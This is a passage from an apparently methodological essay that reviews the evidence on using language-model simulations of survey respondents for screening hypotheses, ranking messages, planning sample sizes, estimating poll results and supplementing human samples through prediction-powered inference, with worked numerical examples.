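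A simulation's prediction of the direction of an effect should overturn a researcher's guess only if the simulation's accuracy is higher than her confidence in that guess, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose she is 70% sure that a message will raise donations, and a simulation that is right 80% of the time predicts a fall. The odds of a rise are then 0.7 × 0.2 to 0.3 × 0.8, or 14 to 24, so she should now expect a fall. If she had been 90% sure, the odds would be 18 to 8, and she should still expect a rise.

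An accuracy of 80% would be useful for open questions, but GPT-4 probably does worse on those. In Cui and colleagues' data, it predicted the direction of an effect more reliably when the human effect was larger, and researchers can often guess large effects already. The model's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent of the researcher's, since it learns from the same literature that shapes the researcher's expectations, so agreement between the two is less reassuring than it seems.

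### Significant results as a filter

The obvious way to screen hypotheses is to simulate an experiment for each and keep those with a significant result. The usefulness of this method depends partly on how often it keeps false hypotheses. Cui and colleagues' data include about 180 main effects that were not significant in people. The models produced significant results for 68 to 83% of them.

The highest rates in the study were 81% for reproducing real effects and 83% for finding effects where there were none. If 30 of 100 hypotheses are true, about 24 true and 58 false ones would pass the screening at these rates. About 30% of the 82 that pass would be true, roughly the same share as before the screening.

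Those two rates belong to different models, so no actual filter works quite like this. The calculation for each model on its own gives:

| Model | True hypotheses that pass (of 30) | False hypotheses that pass (of 70) | Share true among those that pass | Share true among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 47 | 31% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 56 | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | 58 | 28% | 37% |

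GPT-4 is the best filter of the three, but it does only slightly better than random rejection. It rejects 31 hypotheses, including 8 true ones, while rejecting 31 at random would eliminate about 9 true ones. With DeepSeek, a rejected hypothesis is more likely to be true than one that passes.

This is somewhat too harsh, because the rate for nulls includes significant results in either direction. A researcher who predicts that a message raises donations would not pass that hypothesis if the simulation showed a significant fall. If the spurious effects went each way half the time, only half as many false hypotheses would pass, and 44 to 48% of all the hypotheses that passed would be true, a real improvement on 30%. An even split seems optimistic, though, because published hypotheses are mostly plausible, and a model trained on human writing is likely to produce spurious effects in the plausible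 direction.

The human results can be wrong too. Some null results may reflect real effects that the original study was too small to detect. Cui and colleagues suggest that models might detect these effects because the models' answers contain less noise. Some of the published effects are also probably false positives, and a model that reproduces one is scored as correct.

Statistical significance is a poor filter for hypotheses tested on simulated respondents. Whether a difference is significant depends on its size relative to the variation in the answers, and on the number of respondents. Simulated answers vary too little, and simulated respondents are so cheap that anyone can add more until even a tiny difference between two texts becomes significant. Such a result shows that the wording affects the model's answers, but it may not affect people's.

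### Ranking candidates by predicted size

A simulation can exaggerate every effect and still rank them correctly. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and simulated effects of 2, 4 and 6, the simulated ranking is correct, even though all three would pass a significance test. Predicted effect sizes can therefore help researchers choose between messages when a yes-or-no significance result can't.

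The best evidence for ranking comes from a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 the study materials and had it answer as a range of fictional Americans. The predicted effect was the difference between its average answers under two conditions. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85.

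*Nature* published the latest version in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with slightly different totals of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and well-known open-weight models also did well. But the predictions systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the German newspaper taz's report *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, and human forecasters overestimated them too.

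In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.48 for the other two models. GPT-4's correlation was higher for studies from psychology journals (0.60) than for those from management journals (0.35).

Even a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and true effects is useful for choosing which messages to test. The psychologist has twenty messages and money to test four. If the messages raise support for a policy by 2 points on average, and their effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, four messages picked at random will have an average effect of about 2 points, while the four best would average about 3.3. If the true and predicted effects follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, the four messages with the highest predictions will average about 2 + 1.33*r* points. That is 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.5, which is half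 of the possible gain over picking at random, and 3.1 points at 0.85.

She should expect a correlation closer to the lower figure. The correlation of 0.85 covers effects from 70 experiments on different subjects, and predicting which subjects produce larger effects is probably easier than distinguishing between the effects of twenty messages on the same subject. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are closer to her problem because each compares many treatments in a single large experiment. The correlations across the 606 effects in these megastudies were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Many researchers would otherwise rely on one colleague's opinion, so matching a panel of experts would be a clear improvement.

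Results from single studies can be misleading. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the effect sizes in one large study of emotions, gender and social perception. Its forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

Exaggeration distorts a ranking when the effects of some candidates are exaggerated more than those of others. In Cui and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of the main effects that did not involve race but only 41.5% of those that did, and it exaggerated the race-related ones less. If only some of the psychologist's messages mention race, GPT-4 will tend to rank those messages too low. She could rank the two kinds separately and test the best of each. Claude showed no significant gap of this sort (77.8%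 and 81.0%), so the problem depends on the model.

### Planning the sample size

Before an experiment, a researcher has to decide how many people to recruit. The usual aim is a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a comparison of two equal groups at the conventional 5% level, the number of people needed per group is roughly

15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the standardized effect, that is, the effect in standard deviations.

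Suppose the true difference is 2 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 10, so *d* is 0.2 and the study needs about 390 people per group. If a simulation doubles the difference to 4 points and halves the standard deviation to 5, the simulated *d* is 0.8, four times too large. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of *d*, a study planned from the simulation would have only about 25 people per group, one sixteenth of the number needed.

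| Simulated *d* (true value 0.2) | People per group in the plan | Actual chance of a significant result | Smallest estimate that would be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 80% | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 29% | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 11% | 0.57 |

With 25 people per group, the researcher will most likely find no significant effect and may drop a true hypothesis. If the result is significant, her estimate will be nearly three times the true effect or more, because smaller estimates can't reach significance in a sample this small. Another team that uses her estimate to plan a replication will also recruit too few people.

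An error of this size is realistic. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's differences between conditions were on average 147% larger than the human ones, and its standard deviations were 45% smaller. For Claude, the figures were 271% and 52%. Multiplying these averages only roughly estimates the combined error. On the study's overall measure of effect size, the models' values were two to three times the human ones. The middle row of the table is therefore a fairly mild case, but its power of 29% is still unacceptable.

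This task has by far the strictest requirement of the four. To keep the power above 70% when aiming for 80%, a researcher can't overstate *d* by more than about 13%. None of the three models is close to that accurate on average. Halving the simulated effect, as Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' results might suggest, would help only if the exaggeration were about the same everywhere, but Hoq and Weninger's three models differed enormously on a single experiment. It is safer to take the standard deviation from earlier human data and plan for the smallest effect that would still matter in practice, neither of which requires a simulation.

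### Published studies in the training data

A pilot concerns a hypothesis that nobody has tested, so a model's success on published experiments is relevant only if it didn't already know their results. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using these models, says that published experiments are likely to be in the training data and that the key question is how models behave on entirely new designs. Researchers seldom check this. Hullman and colleagues note that, of the 53 simulation studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared model and human predictions on new scenarios.

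The correlations remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't be the main reason for its accuracy there. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues provide more evidence that models can learn something general about experiments. Fine-tuning models on answers from 210 experiments improved their predictions for completely unseen ones.

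Cui and colleagues tested for memorization more indirectly, by checking whether models did better on papers that were older, freely accessible or often cited, which they are more likely to have learned from. None of these comparisons showed a significant difference. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of effects from before 2022 and 68.2% of later ones, which is consistent with memorization, but the gap was only about two points for each of the other models.

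A model may reproduce the result of a famous experiment because it remembers descriptions from textbooks and websites. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Meta's Llama 70B showed a conformity effect of 46%, which looks like a replication of the classic finding that people go along with a group. When the experimenters replaced the surface content of the task, the effect fell to 4%. But a framing effect, in which the description of the options changes the choice, grew after the same kind of replacement, so memory doesn't explain all of these effects.

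*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) suggests less reason to worry that models reproduce human results only because they recognize the study. Rewording the materials and removing identifying details hardly changed the results of four models on two classic studies. After some experiments, the models also had to name the source. One model recognized Joshua Knobe's vignette about the side effects of a decision in every run and another in only 5% of runs, but both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. Both usually recognized the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes for some of it back, but neither behaved as people do.

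Recognizing a study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing it. However, the rewording in *HumanStudy-Bench* kept the structure, quantities and answer options, and a model might still respond to those. Llama's conformity effect is a good reason not to judge a simulation by its success on famous experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can help with her pilots should test it on studies from her field that were published after its training data ended.

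### Mistakes that stay hidden

Anthis and colleagues defend using simulations in pilot studies, arguing that "surfacing interesting possibilities can be more important than avoiding false positives". Hullman and colleagues describe a compatible approach called simulate-then-validate, in which researchers use simulations to help choose which hypotheses and designs to test, but count only the human data as evidence. A false hypothesis that passes the screening leads to one unnecessary experiment, which then shows the researcher that it is false.

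This safeguard doesn't recover true hypotheses that the model rejects. In the example with 100 hypotheses, GPT-4 rejected 8 of the 30 true ones, and nobody will run the experiments that would have confirmed them. The researcher learns that 22 of her 69 tests succeeded but not that she missed 8 true hypotheses, so she can't tell whether the filter is good or discards hypotheses at random.

At the rates Cui and colleagues measured, a lab that screens hypotheses with GPT-4 would discard 58% of real effects that involve race, compared with 23% of other real effects. Its published results would then make race look less important than it is, even if every result were correct.

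Any screening method leaves some hypotheses untested. A psychologist with money to test only four of twenty messages won't learn how well the other sixteen work, whether she chooses by simulation, by intuition or by asking colleagues. So a simulation only has to beat the method it replaces, and it may well do that when ranking hypotheses. But researchers' hunches differ, so a hypothesis that one lab ignores may appeal to another. If many labs screen with the same model, they will all ignore the same hypotheses.

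A small pilot with real people is another option, and often an affordable one. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of cognitive-science experiments, repeated nine of them with new groups of 30 to 50 people. The new groups' results matched the originals with an average R² of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.69 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did slightly better than the new participants on two of the nine and much worse on several others.

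Researchers who screen hypotheses by simulation can find some of its mistakes by also testing a random sample of the rejected hypotheses. If the psychologist tested ten of the 31 that GPT-4 rejected, she could expect two or three to be true, and she would see that the rejected hypotheses were nearly as likely to be true as the ones that passed.

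## Estimating survey results

The main experiment can reveal that a pilot study was wrong, but a survey estimate is usually the final result, so an error in it may go unnoticed. For example, a simulated poll might put support for a policy at 55% when the true figure is 50%. Surveys normally estimate the distribution of answers to each question, so the simulated distribution must be close to the human one for the whole population and for every subgroup the pollster reports. If the survey is also meant to show how answers to different questions are related, the simulation must match those relationships too.

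The usual standard is a random sample of 1,000 people. For a share near 50%, the sample's typical error is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction.

### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Suppose 50% of people would answer yes to a question, and a model asked endlessly would answer yes 55% of the time. The 5-point difference is the model's bias. A finite number of simulated respondents will also miss the model's own 55% by chance. The total error is the sum of the two, and because the chance part averages out to zero, squaring the sum and averaging leaves

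average squared error = bias² + variance / *n*,

where *n* is the number of simulated respondents. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*) for a share *p*, or about 0.25 near 50%. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. With a bias of 5 points, the result is:

| Simulated respondents | Typical error (points) | Margin of error a pollster would report | Chance that the margin includes the truth |
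|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | ±9.8 | 83% |
| 400 | 5.6 | ±4.9 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | ±3.1 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | ±1.0 | almost none |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 simulated respondents barely improves the estimate, but it makes the reported margin much narrower and almost certainly wrong.

The same formula converts a bias into an equivalent human sample. A random sample of people has no bias, so its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting this equal to the squared bias gives

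equivalent human sample = *p*(1 − *p*) / bias².

When support is near 50%, a simulated estimate with a 5-point bias is about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people, and one with a 2-point bias is about as accurate as a sample of 625. To match a poll of 1,000, the bias has to be below 1.6 points. Rarer opinions require a smaller bias to match the same sample size, because a human sample estimates them more precisely. If 10% of people hold the opinion, an estimate with a 5-point bias is only as accurate as a sample of 36.

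This comparison assumes random respondents, which real polls don't get. If the people who answer a poll differ from those who don't in a way that biases the result by 3 points, the poll is worth at most about 280 random respondents, however many people answer. A simulation with the same bias would be just as good.

Simulation also has an advantage for small subgroups. A poll of 1,000 people might include 50 farmers, which gives a typical error of about 7 points for farmers. A simulation with a 5-point bias for farmers would be more accurate. But the pollster would have to measure that bias, and 50 farmers are too few to do so.

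### Intervals that allow for the bias

The conversion requires a known bias, but nobody knows the bias on a question that no one has asked people yet. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how large it tends to be from earlier questions. They deliberately limit the number of simulated respondents, so that the margin of error stays wide enough to cover the bias. For a 95% interval, the simplest version works like this:

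1. Collect earlier questions on similar subjects that real people have answered.
2. Have the model generate many simulated answers to each one.
3. Take the first *k* simulated answers to each question, calculate an ordinary confidence interval from them, and widen it by a fixed factor.
4. Count how often the human average falls outside the interval. Repeat this for every value of *k*.
5. Choose the largest *k* for which the human average falls outside on at most 2.5% of the questions, provided that every smaller *k* also passes.
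6. For the new question, generate only *k* simulated answers and report the widened interval.

The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages are also estimates. When an interval misses the true value, there is about a 50% chance that the human average is even farther from the interval, so the interval misses it too. The observed miss rate is therefore at least about half the real rate.

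In one illustration, the true share is 40% and the model's share is 60%. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and it excludes the true share with about 18 or more.

The chosen *k*, divided by the square of the widening factor, estimates how many people the model is worth. The theory behind this uses the squared bias divided by the variance of the simulated answers, which is the reciprocal of the conversion formula. If a model's biases on different questions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the method should estimate that the model is worth very roughly 100 people. The interval would then extend about 10 points on each side, like that of a 100-person poll.

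Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, on 385 US opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions. For the mathematics questions, the models simulated students to predict how many would answer correctly. The researchers used 60% of the questions to choose *k* and the rest to check the intervals, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The intervals missed the true result about as often as intended or less. The number of people a model was equivalent to varied considerably between models and between the two domains.

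With 200 earlier questions, the proof guarantees only about 85% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, although actual coverage was much closer to 95%. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions of the same kind. Every question gets the same *k*, so the interval is about as narrow for a question the model gets badly wrong as for the others. The guarantee doesn't cover a question that a pollster picks because it is new and unusual, and subgroups need their own calibration.

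### Too little spread

A simulation can get the average answer right but the share of people giving each answer wrong if its answers are too similar. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement. It used a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about performance at work, attitudes to change and engagement. The study gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each with eleven facts such as age, education and position.

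| | Employees | Median of 47 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | 3% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | 38% |

Suppose people's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about 16% answer 6 or 7. A simulation with the same average but 54% of the spread would put only about 3% there, and a pollster would report that hardly anyone feels strongly about the issue. The margin of error would also shrink to 54% of its correct size, as if the sample were about 3.4 times as large.

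Newer models did not solve the problem. In an exploratory comparison, the 11 most recent models had a median spread of 0.46, compared with 0.56 for the older ones. On an overall score from 0 to 1 that combines distributions, correlations and other statistics, the newest release did worse than its predecessor in eight of ten product lines, and in five of them by more than chance would explain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74, though much of that drop comes from the noisiest component of the score. No line improved by more than chance would explain, so a pollster shouldn't assume that a better model will simulate survey responses more accurately.

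Simulated answers vary less than human ones partly because people with the same profile give different answers. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the profile accounted for 19% of the variance, so simulated respondents who gave the average answer for their profile would have a standard deviation √0.19, or 44%, as large as the human one. Models also exaggerate the differences between profiles, which adds variation between profiles but doesn't replace the missing variation within them.

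### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

Asking a model the same question repeatedly mostly doesn't supply the missing variation, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of attempts.

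Jang and colleagues put 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, to 100 simulated respondents. They also repeated some of the questions 50 times with the same respondent, and the answer never changed in 57% of these cases. To match the real distribution, 46 of every 100 simulated answers would have to move to another option. When the model instead estimated the whole population's distribution in a single reply, only 22 would have to move. Giving the simulated respondents the same demographics as the actual Pew respondents did not bring their answers closer to the real distribution.

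Training models as assistants seems to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. On a set of simple distributions, an average of 19 to 20% of answers were in the wrong place before tuning and 34 to 54% after. In another model, whose developers released every intermediate version, the error grew at each stage of this training. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. Raising the temperature can't correct the error, because the model gives one answer too high a probability. In one case the temperature would have to be about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

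Some uses need separate simulated respondents, for instance to ask each one a follow-up question. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description. This reduced the error from 46 to 36 answers per 100. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gap more closely, so the added variation was not just noise.

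Describing the distribution is clearly better for estimating a marginal, but an error of 22 answers per 100 is still far too large for a published poll. A list of percentages also doesn't show how one person's answers are related.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same limit with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. Averaged over the 100 profiles, these probabilities were much closer to the human distributions than the models' single rounded answers were. But when the researchers drew each answer at random from its probabilities, every model reproduced the correlations between questions less well, and for half of the models the match fell by more than half. Independent draws restore the variation in each answer but don't link it to the person's other answers.

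### Which topics and groups are easier to predict

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, examined how accuracy varies by subject. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each question and group, GPT-4o-mini both described the distribution of answers and, separately, answered 20 times as a member of the group. The description was closer to the human distribution for 77% of the 1,680 pairs of question and group.

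Questions about abortion, race and gender seemed to be easier than average. Gong and colleagues inferred this by converting the text of each question into a list of numbers that represent its meaning and checking which numbers went with smaller errors. This indirect method did not rank topics by measured error, so the finding is a hypothesis. It is plausible because Americans' views on these subjects follow ideology closely, and the model was told each group's ideology.

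Ideology had a clearer effect. The estimated averages were most accurate for moderates. Other things being equal, the error was larger by 6.5% of the answer scale for very conservative groups, but by only 1.3% for very liberal ones. Race and gender made little difference.

Some of the error could be predicted without running the model. A statistical formula using only the question's text, the group and the prompt was tested on questions not used to fit it. It explained 53% of the variation in how far the described distribution was from the human one, but only 27% of the variation in the error in the average. For the simulated individuals, similar formulas were worse than having no formula. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions to put to real people, although the formula for the average is too weak to rely on by itself.

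These differences matter less than the overall size of the error. Even when GPT-4o-mini described the distribution of answers, its estimates of group averages were off by a mean of 14.7% of the scale. On a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, an estimate with that much bias is about as accurate as a survey of 12 random people. Better models may well do better, but this test may have been too easy, because the survey came out before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended.

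### Relations between answers

In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate participants in the American National Election Studies who rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The simulated ratings varied too little. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, the effects estimated from them also had the wrong sign in about 32% of cases. A pollster relying on these estimates might report that older people like a group more than younger people do when the opposite is true. Guessing would get the sign wrong half the time, so the simulation was informative, but it wasn't accurate enough to support published conclusions about who holds which opinions.

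Those results are from an early version of ChatGPT. In the Lithuanian survey, which covers models from 2026, the average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the employees and 0.36 for the median model. Simulated people are too consistent, in that those who are positive about one thing are too likely to be positive about others. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked seven possible causal chains that had no significant support in the human data. In each chain, one attitude would affect another through a third. The median model's answers supported two of the seven. They also used each model's answers to fit a formula that predicts performance at work from attitudes and engagement. Only 25 of the 47 formulas predicted real employees' performance better than assuming that everyone was average.

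Choi and colleagues tested whether a small pilot survey can fix such problems. Their data come from 1,466 South Koreans who in May 2020 rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims, mostly about Covid-19, on a four-point scale. The researchers had a profile of each person, with demographics, thinking style and media use. They gave the simulations access to the answers of 74 people at most and tested them on the other 1,392. The main outcome was discernment, a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. They measured three kinds of accuracy:

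- Structural: do twelve characteristics, such as age and faith in intuition, relate to discernment as they do in people? The score is 1 if all the correlations are identical, and it falls if they have the wrong size or the wrong sign.
- Marginal: is discernment distributed as it is among people? The score is the average distance that simulated values would have to move to match, in scale points.
- Individual: does each person's simulated discernment match their own? The scores are a correlation and an average miss.

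| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual correlation | Average individual miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Profile only, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Profile and five pilot examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Profile and five pilot examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
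| Fine-tuned on the pilot, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, answers chosen by an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The best method depends on the target. Of the four methods that need no training, showing examples and asking about all the claims at once gives by far the best distribution but the worst structure. Asking about one claim at a time without examples gives the best structure, but its distribution is twice as far from the human one as the first method's. The fine-tuned model with a classifier leads in three columns, though only its lead in the marginal column is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Two of the simple prompts do slightly better than it on the average individual miss. The other fine-tuned model, which differs only in how it produces its answers, does poorly on almost every measure.

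Checking only the averages would have been misleading here too. When the model was given examples and rated one claim at a time, its average ratings were 2.02 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones, close to the human averages of 2.04 and 3.13. Yet the distribution of discernment was off by 0.41 points, so nearly all of that error must come from the distribution's shape rather than its average.

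The best simulation was also less accurate for some political groups. Its structural score fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among the 215 conservatives, with an uncertainty range of 0.00 to 0.65. Its distribution was furthest off among liberals, at 0.31. Estimates of discernment by political group would therefore have been less accurate than the overall figures suggest.

All the rankings come from one survey, one selection of 74 people and one training run per model. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline of using the 74 people's answers directly. If discernment has a standard deviation of about 0.75, as the average errors suggest, the distribution in a random sample of 74 would typically be off by about 0.1 points. The best simulation was off by 0.17, so the pilot alone may have estimated this distribution at least as well.

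### Survey uses that the evidence permits

| Use | What it requires | What the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| A first guess before a survey, such as whether an opinion is rare or widespread | Shares that are roughly right | Yes, if the model describes the whole distribution |
| An estimate with a wide margin, on a question that resembles many earlier ones | An interval that includes the truth as often as claimed | Yes, after calibration on the earlier questions |
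| A published share with a 3-point margin | A bias below about 1.6 points | No, unless human answers show that the bias is this small |
| A breakdown by subgroup | The same accuracy in every group reported | Only for groups with enough human answers to check |
| Conclusions about how opinions or traits are related | Correlations of the right sign and about the right size | No |

Simulation is of limited use for estimating survey results, because pollsters often have something better. The Lithuanian survey tested a standard statistical method that generates artificial answers from the distributions and correlations in human data. Fitted to answers from 163 other employees, it got an overall score of 0.82, while the best of the 47 language models got 0.81. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend such a method wherever data from a similar population exist. By the same reasoning, a simulation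 of this year's poll should be compared with last year's results, and it is useful only if it predicts the change or the question is new.

The second use suits organizations that ask many similar questions, such as a polling company with years of results or a school with a large bank of test items. Whether the resulting interval is useful depends on the decision. A margin of 10 points is enough to show that a proposal has majority support if the estimate is 75%, but not if it is 52%.

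For the remaining uses, pollsters need real respondents. They can use their answers to correct the simulated ones, which may reduce the number of people they have to ask. An uncorrected simulation is most dangerous when opinion is almost evenly split, because a bias of a few points can make a minority view look like the majority view and lead a government to choose the wrong policy.

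## Replacing part of a human sample

A researcher who already plans to recruit people can recruit fewer and use simulated answers to recover some of the lost precision. The simulation can be useful even if it is biased, because the researcher can measure its bias against the human answers. But it reduces the number of people needed only if its predictions track how individuals differ, and current simulations do this poorly.

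### How the correction works

The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to simulated respondents, treating human answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Survey statisticians have long used a "difference estimator" that works the same way for averages, as Wei and Zhu (2026) note in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*.

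Suppose a city wants to know how strongly residents support a new tram line, on a scale from 0 to 10. It has profiles of 10,000 residents, and a model predicts an answer for each. The city then asks four residents, chosen at random. (A real study would need hundreds, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.)

| | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 5 | 3 |
| Emma | 9 | 5 |
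| Farid | 5 | 5 |
| Grace | 9 | 7 |
| Average of the four | 7 | 5 |
| Average of the other residents | 6 | unknown |

1. Average the human answers, which gives 5.
2. Compare the predictions. They average 7 for the four and 6 for everyone else, so by chance the city picked people whose predicted support is 1 point above normal.
3. Work out how much 1 point of predicted support is worth in real answers. The two people with a prediction of 5 actually averaged 4, and the two with a prediction of 9 averaged 6. Real answers therefore rise by half a point for each predicted point. This is the tuning weight, λ = 0.5.
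4. Subtract the part of the human average that is due to the luck of the draw: 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

In general,

estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the people asked − average prediction for the pool).

The city ignores the predictions if it sets λ to 0 and gives them full weight if it sets λ to 1. At 1, the estimate is 4, which is the pool's average prediction of 6 minus the 2 points by which the model overestimated the four people's answers.

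A constant bias doesn't change the estimate. If every prediction were 2 points higher, the two averages would be 9 and 8, but their difference would still be 1 and the estimate would still be 4.5.

### How accurate the predictions must be

Let the standard deviation be *A* for people's answers and *P* for the predictions, and let *r* be the correlation between the two. If the pool is very large, its average prediction has almost no sampling error. The variance of the estimate from *n* people is then

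(*A*² − 2λ*rAP* + λ²*P*²) / *n*.

This is smallest when λ = *rA*/*P*. Substituting that value leaves

*A*²(1 − *r*²) / *n*.

Without the predictions, the variance is *A*²/*n*. The best weight therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*², so the study needs only that fraction of the people for the same precision. The second column below applies to a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split and the model is equally accurate for both answers.

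| Correlation between answers and predictions | Yes-or-no answers predicted correctly | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 990 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 960 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.71 | 85% | 500 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 190 |

Studies of digital twins have measured a correlation of about 0.2, which reduces the required human sample by 4%. For a survey that pays its respondents $15,000 in total, that saves $600, and the researcher still has to build the simulation. Halving the sample requires a correlation of 0.71.

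A better statistical method can't do much about this. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain that 1 − *r*² is the limit for any valid method of estimating a population average, unless the relationship between answers and predictions is curved. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to curved relationships.

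Adding more simulated respondents doesn't help much either. With *n* real respondents and *N* simulated ones, the reduction in variance is *r*²/(1 + *n*/*N*), so ten simulated respondents for each real one already provide 91% of the largest possible reduction.

The retest ceiling also limits how much the human sample can shrink. If half the variance in people's answers is noise, even knowing everyone's settled views perfectly would only halve the number of people needed.

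So a city that wants only an average still needs predictions that are accurate for individuals. If exact predictions were shuffled among residents, their average would still be correct, but they would not reduce the number of people the city has to survey. Predictions that are 2 points too high for everyone would reduce that number as much as exact ones.

### Treatment effects

In an experiment, the predictions have to be accurate within each condition. Suppose a message raises both real and simulated answers by two standard deviations, but the simulation doesn't predict which readers will be more persuaded than others. The saving is then zero, even though answers and predictions correlate at 0.5 across the whole experiment, which would suggest a saving of 25%. All of that correlation comes from the difference between the conditions.

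Chen and colleagues show that when each person takes part in both conditions, the relevant correlation is between people's actual and predicted changes. This correlation can be higher or lower than the correlation within either condition. For example, a model might accurately predict who supports a policy but not whose mind a message will change.

### Savings in large surveys

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, 37 about opinions and 46 about health. For each survey, they used a pool of more than three million census-survey records with facts such as age, education, occupation and income. They report gains in effective sample size, where a gain of 10% means the estimate is as precise as one from 10% more people.

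| Source of the predictions | Average gain, health questions | Average gain, opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Conventional models trained on the same year's survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

In the opinion survey of 3,544 people, the best language model's predictions were worth about 100 extra respondents. The formulas Wei and Zhu present give the predictions full weight, so tuning that weight might have improved the result. Gains were usually smaller for relationships between variables, such as the link between education and an opinion after accounting for age, sex and race.

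Language models have an advantage on new questions, because a conventional model first needs human answers to learn from. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after 1,000. But self-rated health was one of the most predictable questions in the study, and few opinions are so closely tied to age and income.

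Earlier applications also found modest gains. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman and colleagues. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two surveys and gained up to 14%.

### Digital twins and statistical substitutability

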